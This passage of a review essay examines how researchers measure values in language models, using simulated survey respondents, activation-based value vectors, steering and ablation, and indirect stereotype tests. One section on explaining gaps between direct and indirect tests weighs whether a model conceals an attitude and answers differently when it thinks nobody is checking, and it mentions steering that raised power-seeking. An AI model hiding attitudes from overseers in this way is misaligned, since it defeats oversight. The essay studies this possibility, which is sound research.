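The researchers mapped the choices by training a small neural network to place people and proposals on a plane so that their positions predicted who chose what. They then used the proposals to align the model's plane with the human one. In the main comparisons, the variance in the simulated people's positions was 0.4% to 10.5% of the variance among the real people, so their standard deviation was about 6% to 32% as large. The simulated populations were less spread out than the real ones in all 270 refits of the network from different random starting points.

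The models had little information about each person, which accounts for some of the narrowness. At temperature zero, a model gives the same answer to a question for any two people of the same age, sex and political position, although real people with those traits often disagree. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia acknowledge that such sparse descriptions can restrict the variation. Their result shows that a model can't recreate a population from three facts about each person, but it is weak evidence of how varied the model's own priorities are.

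The direction of the map was also sensitive to the prompt's wording. The original prompt gave a person's political position as a number without explaining which end of the scale was left. When the researchers told one model, Qwen3-32B, that the ends meant extreme left and extreme right, between 20.5% and 28.1% of its choices changed, depending on the country.

In Chile, the researchers calculated how strongly each proposal divided left from right among the real people and among the simulated ones. With the proposals in their original order, adding a short explanation raised the correlation between the two sets of figures from −0.44 to 0.41. The simulated political division had run the wrong way, and now it roughly resembled the human one. But the explanation also moved the variance of the simulated population further from the human figure, from 6.2% of it to 1.6%.

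### Separating the method from the property

When two methods disagree, a researcher needs to know how much of each result comes from the property being measured and how much comes from the method. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several properties by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. One of their rules is that two measures of the same property by different methods should correlate more strongly than two measures of different properties by the same method. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) applies this rule to ergonomic assessments.

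Tests of language models can fail this check. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests of abilities and safety, and examined how similarly the tests ranked the models. In a regression on the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared score format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings more strongly (coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept did (0.138). A test's scores for gender bias also usually had more in common with its own scores for racial bias than with another test's scores for gender bias.

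The same check works for value concepts. In this invented example, a researcher takes every pair of values on a list and measures how similar the two are in meaning and how close they are in priority, meaning how nearly equally the model weighs them. The researcher measures each property with both a rating task and a triplet task. In the triplet task for priority, the model picks which of two values is closer to a third in how much it matters to the model.

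Each task gives every pair of values a score, and the table shows how these scores correlate between tasks. The diagonal shows each task's reliability, measured by correlating its scores with those from a repeat of the same task.

| | Meaning, rating | Priority, rating | Meaning, triplet | Priority, triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, rating | 0.90 | | | |
| Priority, rating | 0.65 | 0.90 | | |
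| Meaning, triplet | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.90 | |
| Priority, triplet | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

All four measures are highly reliable, but the model's answers depend more on whether the question asks for a rating or a choice than on whether it is about meaning or priority. The two ratings correlate at 0.65, although one is supposed to measure meaning and the other priority, while the two measures of meaning correlate at only 0.40.

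The correlation between meaning and priority is only 0.15 when one is measured with ratings and the other with a triplet task. If values with similar meanings tended to have similar priorities, that would raise the correlation whichever methods the researcher used.

A simple model puts numbers on this. Suppose the variance in each set of scores has four independent sources: something common to all four measures (c), the property (p), the method (m) and noise. Two measures correlate to the extent that they share sources, so

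c = 0.15 (different property, different method)

c + p = 0.40 (same property, different method)

c + m = 0.65 (different property, same method)

The property therefore accounts for 25% of the variance and the method for 50%. Another 15% is common to all four measures, and the remaining 10% is noise, so the reliability is 0.90.

A researcher who used only ratings would find that two very reliable measures correlate at 0.65, and could easily conclude that similarity in meaning reveals a model's priorities.

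## Do distances inside the model measure values better than its ratings?

Training can teach a model to give acceptable answers, and the model may also misuse a rating scale. Measuring values from the model's activations is appealing because it doesn't rely on the model's answers.

Distances inside the model have an advantage over its ratings, but it is smaller than it looks. A model's answers come from its activations, so training that changes the answers changes the activations too. The researcher also has to choose the texts, the layer and how to calculate the distances, and these choices can affect the map as much as the wording of a question affects ratings.

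### Two ways to get a value vector

Both common methods start with two sets of texts, one that expresses a value and one that doesn't. The researcher runs the model on each text and records a vector of its activations.

The simpler method subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average of texts that express the value) − (average of texts that don't)

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* applies this method to models' replies to 26,334 questions from real users. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the replies by whether they expressed each of Schwartz's ten values.

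The second method trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. For a text with activations h, the classifier calculates

probability that the text expresses the value = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where sigmoid turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that sort the texts best, and the value vector is w, scaled to a length of 1. Jin and colleagues use this method and find that 100 pairs of texts per value are enough.

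The two vectors usually differ because the classifier's vector also depends on how much each activation varies among texts of the same kind. A small difference in averages can get more weight than a large one if it is more consistent. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the formula for one standard classifier, which multiplies the difference in averages by the inverse of the covariance matrix. If the activations are uncorrelated, this divides each difference by that activation's variance.

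Suppose a model has only two activations, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1.

| | Difference in averages | Classifier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | (3, 1) | (1/3, 1) |
| Obedience | (3, −1) | (1/3, −1) |
| Cosine between the two | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The first method makes loyalty and obedience look very similar, and the second makes them look like opposites, although both use the same activations.

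The two methods disagree less in real models. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* used both to find a direction for each of six kinds of moral concern in a small open model, OLMo-2 1B. The two directions for the same concern had an average cosine of about 0.7. However, at the model's first layer, the average cosine between different concerns was 0.41 with differences in averages and 0.22 with classifier weights.

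Once there is a vector for each value, the cosines between them yield a map just as ratings do.

The choice of texts can change what a vector stands for. When Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o for texts that did or didn't express security, the security texts contained many words like "online", "digital" and "financial". A classifier trained on these texts would partly learn to recognise computer security. Of the 25 most frequent words in the security texts, 22 were missing from the same list for the other texts. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite each security text so that the characters acted against the value but the setting stayed the same. This cut the number of missing words to 8.

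### Directions for moral foundations

The six moral concerns come from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that human moral judgment draws on care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* trained a classifier for each foundation on 32 moral sentences, each matched with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic.

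In the layers where the six directions were stable, the average cosine between them was about 0.26. It would have been 1 if the model had a single direction for "this is about morality", and 0 if the six directions had nothing in common. Six vectors of length 1 would have an average cosine of 0.26 if each had a component of 0.51 along one shared direction and they were otherwise unrelated, since 0.51² is 0.26.

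To check whether the method itself produced the overlap, the study built six non-moral directions in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013. But when the study compared all six concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, instead of giving each its own matched set, the average rose to 0.53, making these unrelated concepts look twice as similar as the six moral ones. The similarities on a map of value vectors can therefore depend on what the researchers compared the value texts with, so it helps to check this when reading one.

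The controls make it unlikely that the moral overlap comes from the method alone, but it could still reflect emotion rather than morality. Moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, and the matched neutral ones are not. Sentiment was one of the six control concepts, but a single emotional direction can't show whether several emotional directions would overlap. Testing that would take a set of emotional but non-moral concepts, each with its own neutral sentences. The study acknowledges this gap.

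Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, should form one group, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind groups together, should form another. The study tested this by comparing the predicted division with every other way of splitting the six foundations into two groups of three. Only ten such divisions exist, including the predicted one, so even if it had fitted best, its p-value would have been 1/10. The test could therefore never have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

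The p-values in the main model ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, so the predicted division never ranked higher than fourth out of ten. These results don't support the theory's grouping, but they can't rule out a weak version of it. With eight foundations, there would have been 35 divisions, and the p-value could have been as low as 0.029.

A check with different texts gave a more worrying result. The study recalculated the directions in a larger model, OLMo-2 7B, from 30 short moral scenarios that other researchers had published and tested on people. It used differences in averages for both sets of texts. Directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 between the two sets, while directions for different foundations within the published set had an average cosine of at least 0.42 at every layer. The choice of texts therefore mattered more than the foundation, which is the reverse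 of what Campbell and Fiske's rule requires.

Using five scenarios per foundation makes the directions noisy, which lowers the first set of figures, and sharing a set of neutral texts raises the second. Even a cosine of 0.2 shows some agreement, because two unrelated directions among thousands of activations would have a cosine very close to 0. Still, a direction labelled "authority" seems to depend heavily on which sentences about authority were used to compute it.

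### Moral, grammatical and economic goodness

People can tell that a sentence is grammatical even if it describes a crime. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models also distinguish between kinds of goodness, such as morality and grammaticality. They took 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. A second set of 68 sentences mentioned a cheap or expensive object in the background, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist. Human raters' scores for morality and grammaticality had a correlation of only 0.05.

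The models also rated the sentences. The table shows how strongly some of these ratings correlated with the property they were supposed to measure and with people's moral ratings.

| Model | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with morality | Economic ratings with real prices | Economic ratings with morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
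| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

Qwen 2.5 7B gave a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children a grammar score of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. Moral content affected the models' ratings of grammar and price, with little effect in the other direction.

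The economic results are harder to interpret than the grammatical ones because Cho and colleagues used retail prices as the correct answers and didn't ask people to rate economic value. People might also have given an object a low rating when the sentence described a horrible act, so mixing moral and economic value may not be unique to models.

The researchers then examined the activations of the open models. They subtracted the average activations for 48 immoral actions from those for 48 moral ones to get a moral vector, and made grammatical and economic vectors in a similar way. They scored each sentence on a vector by taking the inner product of the sentence's activations with that vector. In Qwen 2.5 7B, moral and grammatical scores correlated at up to 0.75, so the activations mixed morality with grammar, as the ratings did.

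A map from one layer needs caution because the results can change between layers. The correlation between the moral and economic scores was 0.37 at layer 9 and −0.80 at layer 17, so a researcher who looked at only one of these layers could conclude either that the model treats morality and price as alike or that it treats them as opposites. The model's ratings, by contrast, gave a single answer.

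Distances between vectors could mislead someone mapping values, because two vectors may be close simply because both contain some moral goodness, even if the values have little else in common. Pleasantness alone doesn't seem to explain this mixture, since Cho and colleagues found in supplementary analyses that valence (how pleasant something is) did not account for the link between morality and price.

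### One axis for "good" and "true"

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue that many different judgments depend on one direction in a model's activations. They gave Qwen 2.5 14B 175 statements about values, such as that abortion should be legal, and asked it to support or oppose each one. They used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the activations varied most. At layer 28, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and a statement's position along it correlated with the model's answer at 0.89. No other component they examined had a correlation above 0.3.

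The same direction also worked in tasks unrelated to support for policies. When the model judged whether 80 words were positive or negative, the words' positions along this direction correlated at 0.96 with their positions on a separate valence axis. When the model judged statements such as "a comes before b", the correlation with an axis for true and false was 0.995. Lu and colleagues call the direction the valence-assent axis because it seems to combine how good something is with whether the model agrees.

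They tested its influence by steering the model along it:

new activations = old activations + α × vector

A positive α pushes the model in the vector's direction, and a negative α pushes it the other way. Steering along the axis made the model judge news headlines as more positive or more negative. It also changed the model's choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on choices between neutral words like "apple" and "banana". Steering changed the model's reasoning too. For example, the steered model defended the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet by writing that "i" comes before "h". The effects on value judgments, headlines and reasoning appeared in all eight models tested.

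The steering results are better evidence for a shared axis than the high correlations. If true and false statements form two well-separated groups, any direction that separates them will put the statements in nearly the same positions. Two directions can therefore have a correlation of 0.995 even if they aren't nearly identical. The axis also leaves almost three quarters of the variance unexplained, so models represent much more about a value statement than whether they agree with it.

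This study also shows that a model's activations can reflect a merely polite answer. Lu and colleagues took the activations from the last position in the prompt, just before the model replied. The axis mostly reflects the answer the model is about to give. In smaller models, it matched the model's own answers more closely than the correct ones. If a model has been trained to endorse honesty when asked, the axis will reflect that endorsement, whether or not it is merely polite.

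A value map could also reflect this axis, since two value vectors may look similar just because the model approves of both values. A researcher can check by removing the part of each vector that lies along the axis. For example, suppose two value vectors have a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.5, and each has a component of 0.6 along the axis. The cosine between what remains is

(0.5 − 0.6²) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.14/0.64 = 0.22

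More than half of the apparent similarity came from shared approval.

### Opposed values with similar vectors

Some of the value vectors that Jin and colleagues derived from Llama 2 7B were similar even though the values are opposed, including those for security and self-direction. Shared approval might help to explain this.

The researchers made each vector by contrasting characters who act on a value with characters who act against it. Taking sensible precautions and making up your own mind both sound admirable, while being careless or easily led does not. The two classifiers could therefore have learned some of the same contrast between admirable and less admirable behaviour, but nobody can tell from the cosines alone whether they did.

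Abootorabi and colleagues found a pattern closer to Schwartz's, with high cosines for compatible values and low or negative ones for conflicting values. They centred the vectors first, whereas Jin and colleagues compared the classifier weights without centring them. Centring could have removed a general contrast between good and bad behaviour. The studies also used different texts and lists of values, so centring may explain only part of the difference. The high cosine therefore doesn't yet show that Llama 2 misunderstands the conflict between security and self-direction.

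### Values with and without a prompt

A model can express a value such as tradition with or without being told to. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* tries to separate the two cases. The researchers collected replies under both conditions and calculated two vectors for each value, one prompted and one unprompted.

They then divided each pair of vectors into a shared axis and a difference axis. If the vectors are equally long and point in roughly the same direction, the shared axis points along their sum and the difference axis along their difference. For example, if the unprompted vector is (2, 1) and the prompted one is (2, −1), their sum is (4, 0) and their difference is (0, 2). The shared axis therefore lies along the first activation, which is 2 in both conditions, and the difference axis lies along the second, which changes from 1 to −1.

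When the researchers mapped the ten shared axes, they found groups that resembled Schwartz's. The difference axes showed no such arrangement. However, the shared axes match the theoretical circle less closely than the map suggests. The table shows how closely each set of axes matched the circle after Procrustes fitting, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Four groups, shared axes | Four groups, random directions | Ten values, shared axes | Ten values, random directions | Ten values, shuffled labels |
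|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

For the ten values, the shared axes fitted better than shuffled labels in all three models, but hardly better than random directions in two of them. This is puzzling because random directions have nothing to do with values and should fit no better than shuffled labels. Until someone explains the gap between the two baselines, only Qwen 2.5 7B provides much evidence of the full circle. With four groups, even random directions score above 0.5, because four points are easy to fit.

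If the pattern is real, it would appear in what a model's unprompted replies share with its replies when told to hold a value. This favours the knowledge reading, since a model needs to know what tradition looks like in both cases, but doesn't need to prioritise tradition itself to follow an instruction to do so. The result fits the finding that embeddings of questionnaire items also contain much of the circle.

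It isn't decisive, though. A sincere person and an actor may draw on the same understanding of honesty, so the shared part could still play a role in the model's own priorities. The difference axes could also contain priorities even though they don't form a circle, because priorities don't have to form one.

A more basic problem is that such vectors can't rank values. The method averages the replies that express a value separately from those that don't, so it ignores how many there are of each. If one model expresses benevolence in 80% of its unprompted replies and another in 10%, they can still have the same benevolence vector. The percentages are better evidence of the models' priorities than the vector is.

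Directions for moral conflicts have the same limitation. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* trained classifiers to recognise dilemmas between two foundations, such as one in which a nurse breaks the rules to give a dying patient a painkiller. The two foundations explained part of each dilemma's direction, and on average they contributed about equally to that part. The study suggests that the model represents the conflict without resolving it. But the classifiers only learned to separate dilemmas from neutral sentences, so there is little reason to expect their directions to show which side the model would take.

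### Readable directions that a model doesn't use

A classifier may detect a value from activations that have little effect on what the model writes. In the same way, a speedometer needle shows a car's speed, but moving the needle by hand won't make the car go faster.

Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, showed this with a classifier that detects true statements in Gemma 2 9B. They split the model's activations into simpler features, then ranked these by importance to the classifier and by influence on the model's output. The rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Disabling features that mattered to both the classifier and the output changed the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the classifier and 1% for random features.

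Similarly, the vector that recognises a value most accurately isn't necessarily the best one for changing a model. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* trained classifiers that recognised value expression very accurately, then steered models with the classifiers' weights. For unprompted values in Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised the target value's score on a six-point questionnaire by 1.72 points, while steering with the difference in averages raised it by 2.41.

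*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites starker cases from other areas. In research on AI agents, a classifier could read the relevant information almost perfectly from the activations, yet the agents failed to act on it. The paper also cites the reverse, where directions can steer a model although a classifier can't read anything from them.

A map of value vectors may therefore show distinctions that are present in the activations but have little effect on what the model does. Supporting the organisation reading requires evidence that the model uses these distinctions.

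### What steering adds

Steering can provide some of that evidence. If adding a vector for benevolence makes a model's advice more benevolent, and adding a random vector of the same size doesn't, the benevolence vector can influence the model as its label suggests. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* reports such effects outside questionnaires as well. In a set of text adventure games, steering Qwen 2.5 7B towards power increased its power-seeking, while steering towards benevolence reduced it.

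The random vector matters because any large enough change to the activations will affect the model's output. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* found that steering along its moral directions changed the output, but treats the result as preliminary because it had no random directions for comparison. A vector for a related concept provides an even stricter comparison. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, includes a direction for ordinary social norms alongside its five moral ones.

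Cosines may also predict the side effects of steering. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) changed the vectors for individual words along one quality and found that other qualities shifted in proportion to the cosines between the qualities' directions. If value vectors behave the same way, a high cosine between loyalty and obedience would predict that steering a model towards loyalty also makes it more obedient. A map showing this would be useful even if it didn't show which value the model puts first.

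Steering can't show how a model behaves when nobody interferes. A researcher may be able to push one model towards power and another towards benevolence, whatever either would have done without steering. Successful steering also doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction used to steer it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found a direction that could change the language a model wrote in, but removing it didn't completely erase the model's information about language, so that information was evidently stored elsewhere too.

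Removing a direction, known as ablation, is a more direct test of whether a model uses it. When Cho and colleagues removed their moral vector from Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation between the model's economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and its grammar ratings improved too. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change. This is good evidence that moral information had been interfering with the model's economic and grammar judgments.

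However, removing the moral component didn't work reliably, so the researchers reversed it instead. Ordinary ablation would change a sentence's moral score from 3 to 0, while their version changed it to −3. The result therefore shows that the direction affects economic ratings, but it doesn't show exactly how the model would rate prices with no moral information.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, used steering to compare a model's understanding of a value with its choices. They trained classifiers on abstract descriptions of ten values, including curiosity and discipline, in six open models. The classifiers also detected the values in stories that never named them. Steering with the classifiers' weights changed the models' judgments of such stories and their choices in concrete situations, such as whether to hunt for treasure or go to a piano class. But it didn't change their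 judgments of whether an abstract description was related to the value.

The abstract descriptions may have been too clear-cut for steering to affect. GPT-4o wrote them from sentences that were either strictly relevant to a value or irrelevant to it, whereas the researchers left out stories on which a model already had a firm opinion. A fairer comparison would use abstract descriptions as ambiguous as the stories. If the difference remained, it would show that a model's choices can change while its understanding of the values stays the same, as when models X and Y shared a concept map but gave opposite advice about Saturday.

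## Do indirect tests reveal values that models do not state?

Indirect tests reveal associations that models don't state when asked, but there is little evidence that the models hold these associations as values. Most of the tests need only written answers, so they also work on commercial models. The research is mainly about social stereotypes, not Schwartz's values, but the problem of interpretation is much the same.

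### Three meanings of "implicit"

In human psychology, an implicit attitude is one that arises automatically, before the person has had time to reflect. Someone who immediately feels distrust on hearing an accent has an implicit attitude, even if they sincerely reject the prejudice a moment later.

Researchers who study language models usually mean something weaker by "implicit", that they found the attitude without asking about it. Arunasalam, Pickering and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, instead use the word for principles that guide a choice although the instructions never mention them, such as a liking for local shops that affects where someone buys fruit. Values that are implicit in this sense need not be automatic, since a person can spend an hour comparing shops.

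### What reaction times add

Psychologists introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998 to measure automatic attitudes. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* used it to study attitudes toward Straattaal, a youth variety of Dutch that borrows words from Sranan, Papiamento, English and languages spoken by Moroccan families.

Participants sorted words and names with two keys. In one part of the test, Straattaal words shared a key with names like Samira, which suggest a migration background, and Standard Dutch words shared the other key with names like Thomas. In another part, the names swapped keys. People who associate Straattaal with migrants should be faster in the first part. The score is

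D = (average time with the unexpected pairing − average time with the expected pairing) / standard deviation of the times

Someone who averages 900 milliseconds with the unexpected pairing and 700 with the expected one, with a standard deviation of 250, scores 0.8. The 83 participants averaged 0.99 on a scale from −2 to 2.

In an IAT, "doekoe" is a Straattaal word whichever names share its key, so everyone has to give the same answers and only the speed differs. A model's written answer has no counterpart to this difference in speed, because the model does about the same amount of computation for each word fragment however strong the association is. The nearest substitute might be the probability the model gives to each possible answer, but that measures how strongly it favours an answer, not whether the answer was automatic.

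Psychologists also disagree about what the IAT measures in people. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, contrast two views. The older view is that the scores reveal personal attitudes that people can't or won't express. The newer view is that they reflect which things a person has repeatedly encountered together, so someone could score high for a stereotype they reject.

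### Pairing words with groups

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the two keys with a written task. To test for the stereotype that science is for boys, they listed seven science subjects and seven arts and humanities subjects together in random order, and told the model to write either "girl" or "boy" after each one. The prompt didn't mention stereotypes or allow "neither" as an answer.

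In one run, GPT-4 paired five of the seven arts and humanities subjects with "girl" and five of the seven sciences with "boy". The score is

bias = N(girl, arts) / N(girl) + N(boy, science) / N(boy) − 1

where N(girl, arts) is the number of arts and humanities subjects paired with "girl", and N(girl) is the number of subjects of any kind paired with "girl". The other two terms work the same way. GPT-4's score in this run is therefore 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. A score of 1 means that every pairing fits the stereotype, 0 means no bias overall, and −1 means that every pairing goes against it. (Apsel and Jones divide by the number of words in each category instead, which gives a slightly different score if the model uses one answer more than the other.)

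The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and four smaller open models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found bias on 19 of the 21, and it tended to be stronger in larger models. In one example, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black".

GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on direct tests. When a question about social groups didn't contain enough information for an answer, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports a similar gap between direct and indirect tests for seven models in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but when they paired words with groups, in most cases they matched more of the negative words with "transgender" and more of the positive ones with "cisgender".

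Some of this gap may arise because the two tests allow different answers. On the direct test, a model can avoid a stereotype by declining to choose. On the word test, it has to pair every word with one group or the other, so it can avoid bias only by splitting the words fairly evenly and ignoring an obvious pattern in the list.

### What happens when people take the word test

The Straattaal study gave the word test to models and people. Seven models paired 75 Straattaal words and their Standard Dutch equivalents with names. All seven linked Straattaal with a migration background. Their average scores ranged from 0.05 for Qwen3 30B to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with GPT-5.1 at 0.80.

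Forty Dutch speakers then each took a shorter version of the test four times, with six words of each kind. Their average score was 0.84. In 100 of the 160 tests, they gave every Straattaal word to the person with a migration background and every Standard Dutch word to the other person. The researchers infer that many participants noticed the two kinds of words and deliberately applied one rule to the whole list. They conclude that the test is indirect but not necessarily implicit in the psychological sense.

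Nothing in the task prevents deliberate answers, so a high score can't show that an association is automatic in people. There is even less reason to think it shows this in a model. A strong automatic association could also produce perfect scores on such an easy list, and the study reports no reaction times for this task.

The association also appeared in the models' direct ratings. When asked to rate each variety on a 100-point scale from "without migration background" to "with migration background", GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated Straattaal about 50 points higher than Standard Dutch, compared with 45 points for people. Models with higher scores on the word test tended to give more stereotypical ratings, with a correlation of 0.58 when the prompt didn't name the varieties or groups and about 0.7 when it did. In people, IAT scores and ratings correlated at only 0.19. The correlations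 for models come from seven models under three sets of instructions, but they fit the researchers' suggestion that models use the same learned associations in both tasks.

This association is also partly accurate, since migrants' languages supplied many of the words. A model may pair "doekoe" with Samira because it has learned something about Dutch, without rating Samira any lower than Thomas.

### Mapping free associations

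In a free-association task, the model sees a cue word and responds with the first words it associates with that cue. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this task in *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations*, partly because models may have seen the standard moral questionnaires in training. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for up to three responses to each of about 12,000 cues and repeated this 100 times. They then linked the cues to the responses in a network and built another network from the answers of about 90,000 people.

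They then took 626 words from a published dictionary of moral terms, scored virtues as 1 and vices as −1, and let the scores spread along the links:

new scores = α × (scores arriving from linked words) + (1 − α) × starting scores

Here α sets how far the scores spread. Suppose a network contains only "mother", "birth" and "life", with one link from "mother" to "birth" and an equally strong one from "birth" to "life". If "mother" starts at 1, the other words start at 0 and α is 0.75, the scores settle at 0.41 for "mother", 0.30 for "birth" and 0.16 for "life". (The method scales the links so that words with many neighbours don't dominate.)

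The resulting scores correlated with people's moral ratings of the same words at 0.29 for Llama's network and 0.28 for the human one. The most negative words included "vomit", "hurt" and "dirty" in the human network, and "prejudice", "discrimination" and "dishonest" in Llama's. People also gave more concrete responses than Llama.

But these scores can't show what Llama approves of, because the dictionary determines which words start with positive or negative scores. If "mother" started at −1 in the small example, the scores would settle at −0.41, −0.30 and −0.16, even though the network would be the same. A model that opposed everything listed as a virtue in the dictionary could give the same associations, and get the same moral scores, as a model that supported it. The method is therefore better evidence of how Llama connects moral words than of its values.

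Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, used similar networks to look for social biases in Mistral, Llama 3, Claude Haiku and people. They activated a word such as "woman" or "man", let the activation spread through the network, and compared how much of it reached adjectives such as "compassionate" and "forceful". All four networks contained gender stereotypes, which were strongest in the human one.

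Other results were mixed. "Muslim" had more positive associations in all three models than in people. The researchers also compared Democrats with Republicans on eight emotions, and every difference in Llama 3's network was the reverse of the human one. But they used people's ratings of the words to decide which associations were positive or emotional, so these scores also depend on human evaluations. The human network had about 317,000 links and Haiku's had about 65,000, which makes small differences between the networks hard to interpret.

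### Values in everyday tasks

Arunasalam and colleagues came closer to testing priorities, because their tasks involved trade-offs. They gave 30 everyday tasks to 100 people in the United States and to six models, mostly in 2024. Each model did every task 100 times. The table shows four of the tasks.

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Buy fruit at a farmers' market for $50 instead of a chain store for $45 | 76% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100%, the other five at most 5% |
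| Pay $15 instead of $12.50 for a battery from a shop that doesn't sell customers' data | 70% | All six 100% |
| Choose the most eco-friendly flight at a higher price | 28% | Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 50%, the others 0% to 17% |
| Add a tip to a restaurant bill | 19.1% on average | From 9.0% (GPT-3.5) to 18.9% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |

In all 30 tasks, at least some of the models differed significantly from people, and in 21 tasks all six did. But the tests compared the spread of 100 people's answers with the spread of one model's repeated answers, so these differences don't mean that the models usually had unusual values. A model that always pays for privacy agrees with 70% of people, but it counts as different because it never makes the choice that the other 30% made.

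The choices are also hard to trace to a single value. Someone may prefer the farmers' market because it is local or because the fruit tastes better, and a 9% tip could reflect a poor guess about American custom. All six models' choices shifted substantially in the tasks where the researchers changed the order of the options, but no order made them match people's choices. Paraphrasing the prompts usually had little effect.

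The study shows which options these models picked when nobody mentioned values. It can't show that the choices contradict the models' stated values, because the researchers never asked the models to state any. They could ask each model how much weight privacy or the environment should get in a purchase, then compare the answer with its choices.

### Explaining the gap

When a model rejects a stereotype but follows it in an indirect test, there are at least four possible explanations. Each predicts something different.

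| Explanation | What a researcher should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| The model conceals an attitude | Its direct answers change when it has reason to think that nobody is checking, or its activations show the attitude while it denies having it |
| Training changed only its direct answers | Its pairings are the same before and after that training, but its direct answers differ |
| It knows the stereotype and takes the task to be about it | It gives the same pairings when asked what most people would expect, and different ones when asked to be fair |
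| The two tests measure different things | The gap shrinks when both tests have the same format and allow the same answers |

The evidence for concealment is weak. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) had ChatGPT-4o pair words about home and work with Sara or John. It gave all the home words to Sara and all the work words to John. When Hills asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and offered to redo the list on another basis. Hills got similar results in more than ten repetitions and with models from three other companies. A model that was hiding a bias would be unlikely to point it out so readily. However, models often describe their own behaviour inaccurately, so the reply shows that ChatGPT-4o could recognise the stereotype, but not that the stereotype caused its first answer.

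Research on models' internal states also provides evidence against concealment. *Aligned but Blind*, by Sun, Mao and colleagues, compared models before and after alignment training, which teaches them to behave in ways people approve of. When the context left it unclear whether words such as "black" and "white" referred to race, the models tended not to represent race in their early layers after this training, though they did before it. A model is unlikely to be hiding its attitude to race if it hasn't represented the question as being about race.

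In the same work, alignment training made the pairings more biased. This is evidence against the simplest version of the training explanation, under which the pairings would stay the same. Sun and colleagues think the trained models failed to apply their safeguards because they didn't recognise the topic. So perhaps training teaches a model to avoid bias only when it recognises a sensitive subject.

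Apsel and Jones provide some support for this. They gave four families of models the word test on 15 stereotypes, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Model family | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is more informative than the GPT one because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, Claude Opus 4.1. For GPT, they had to compare two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3.

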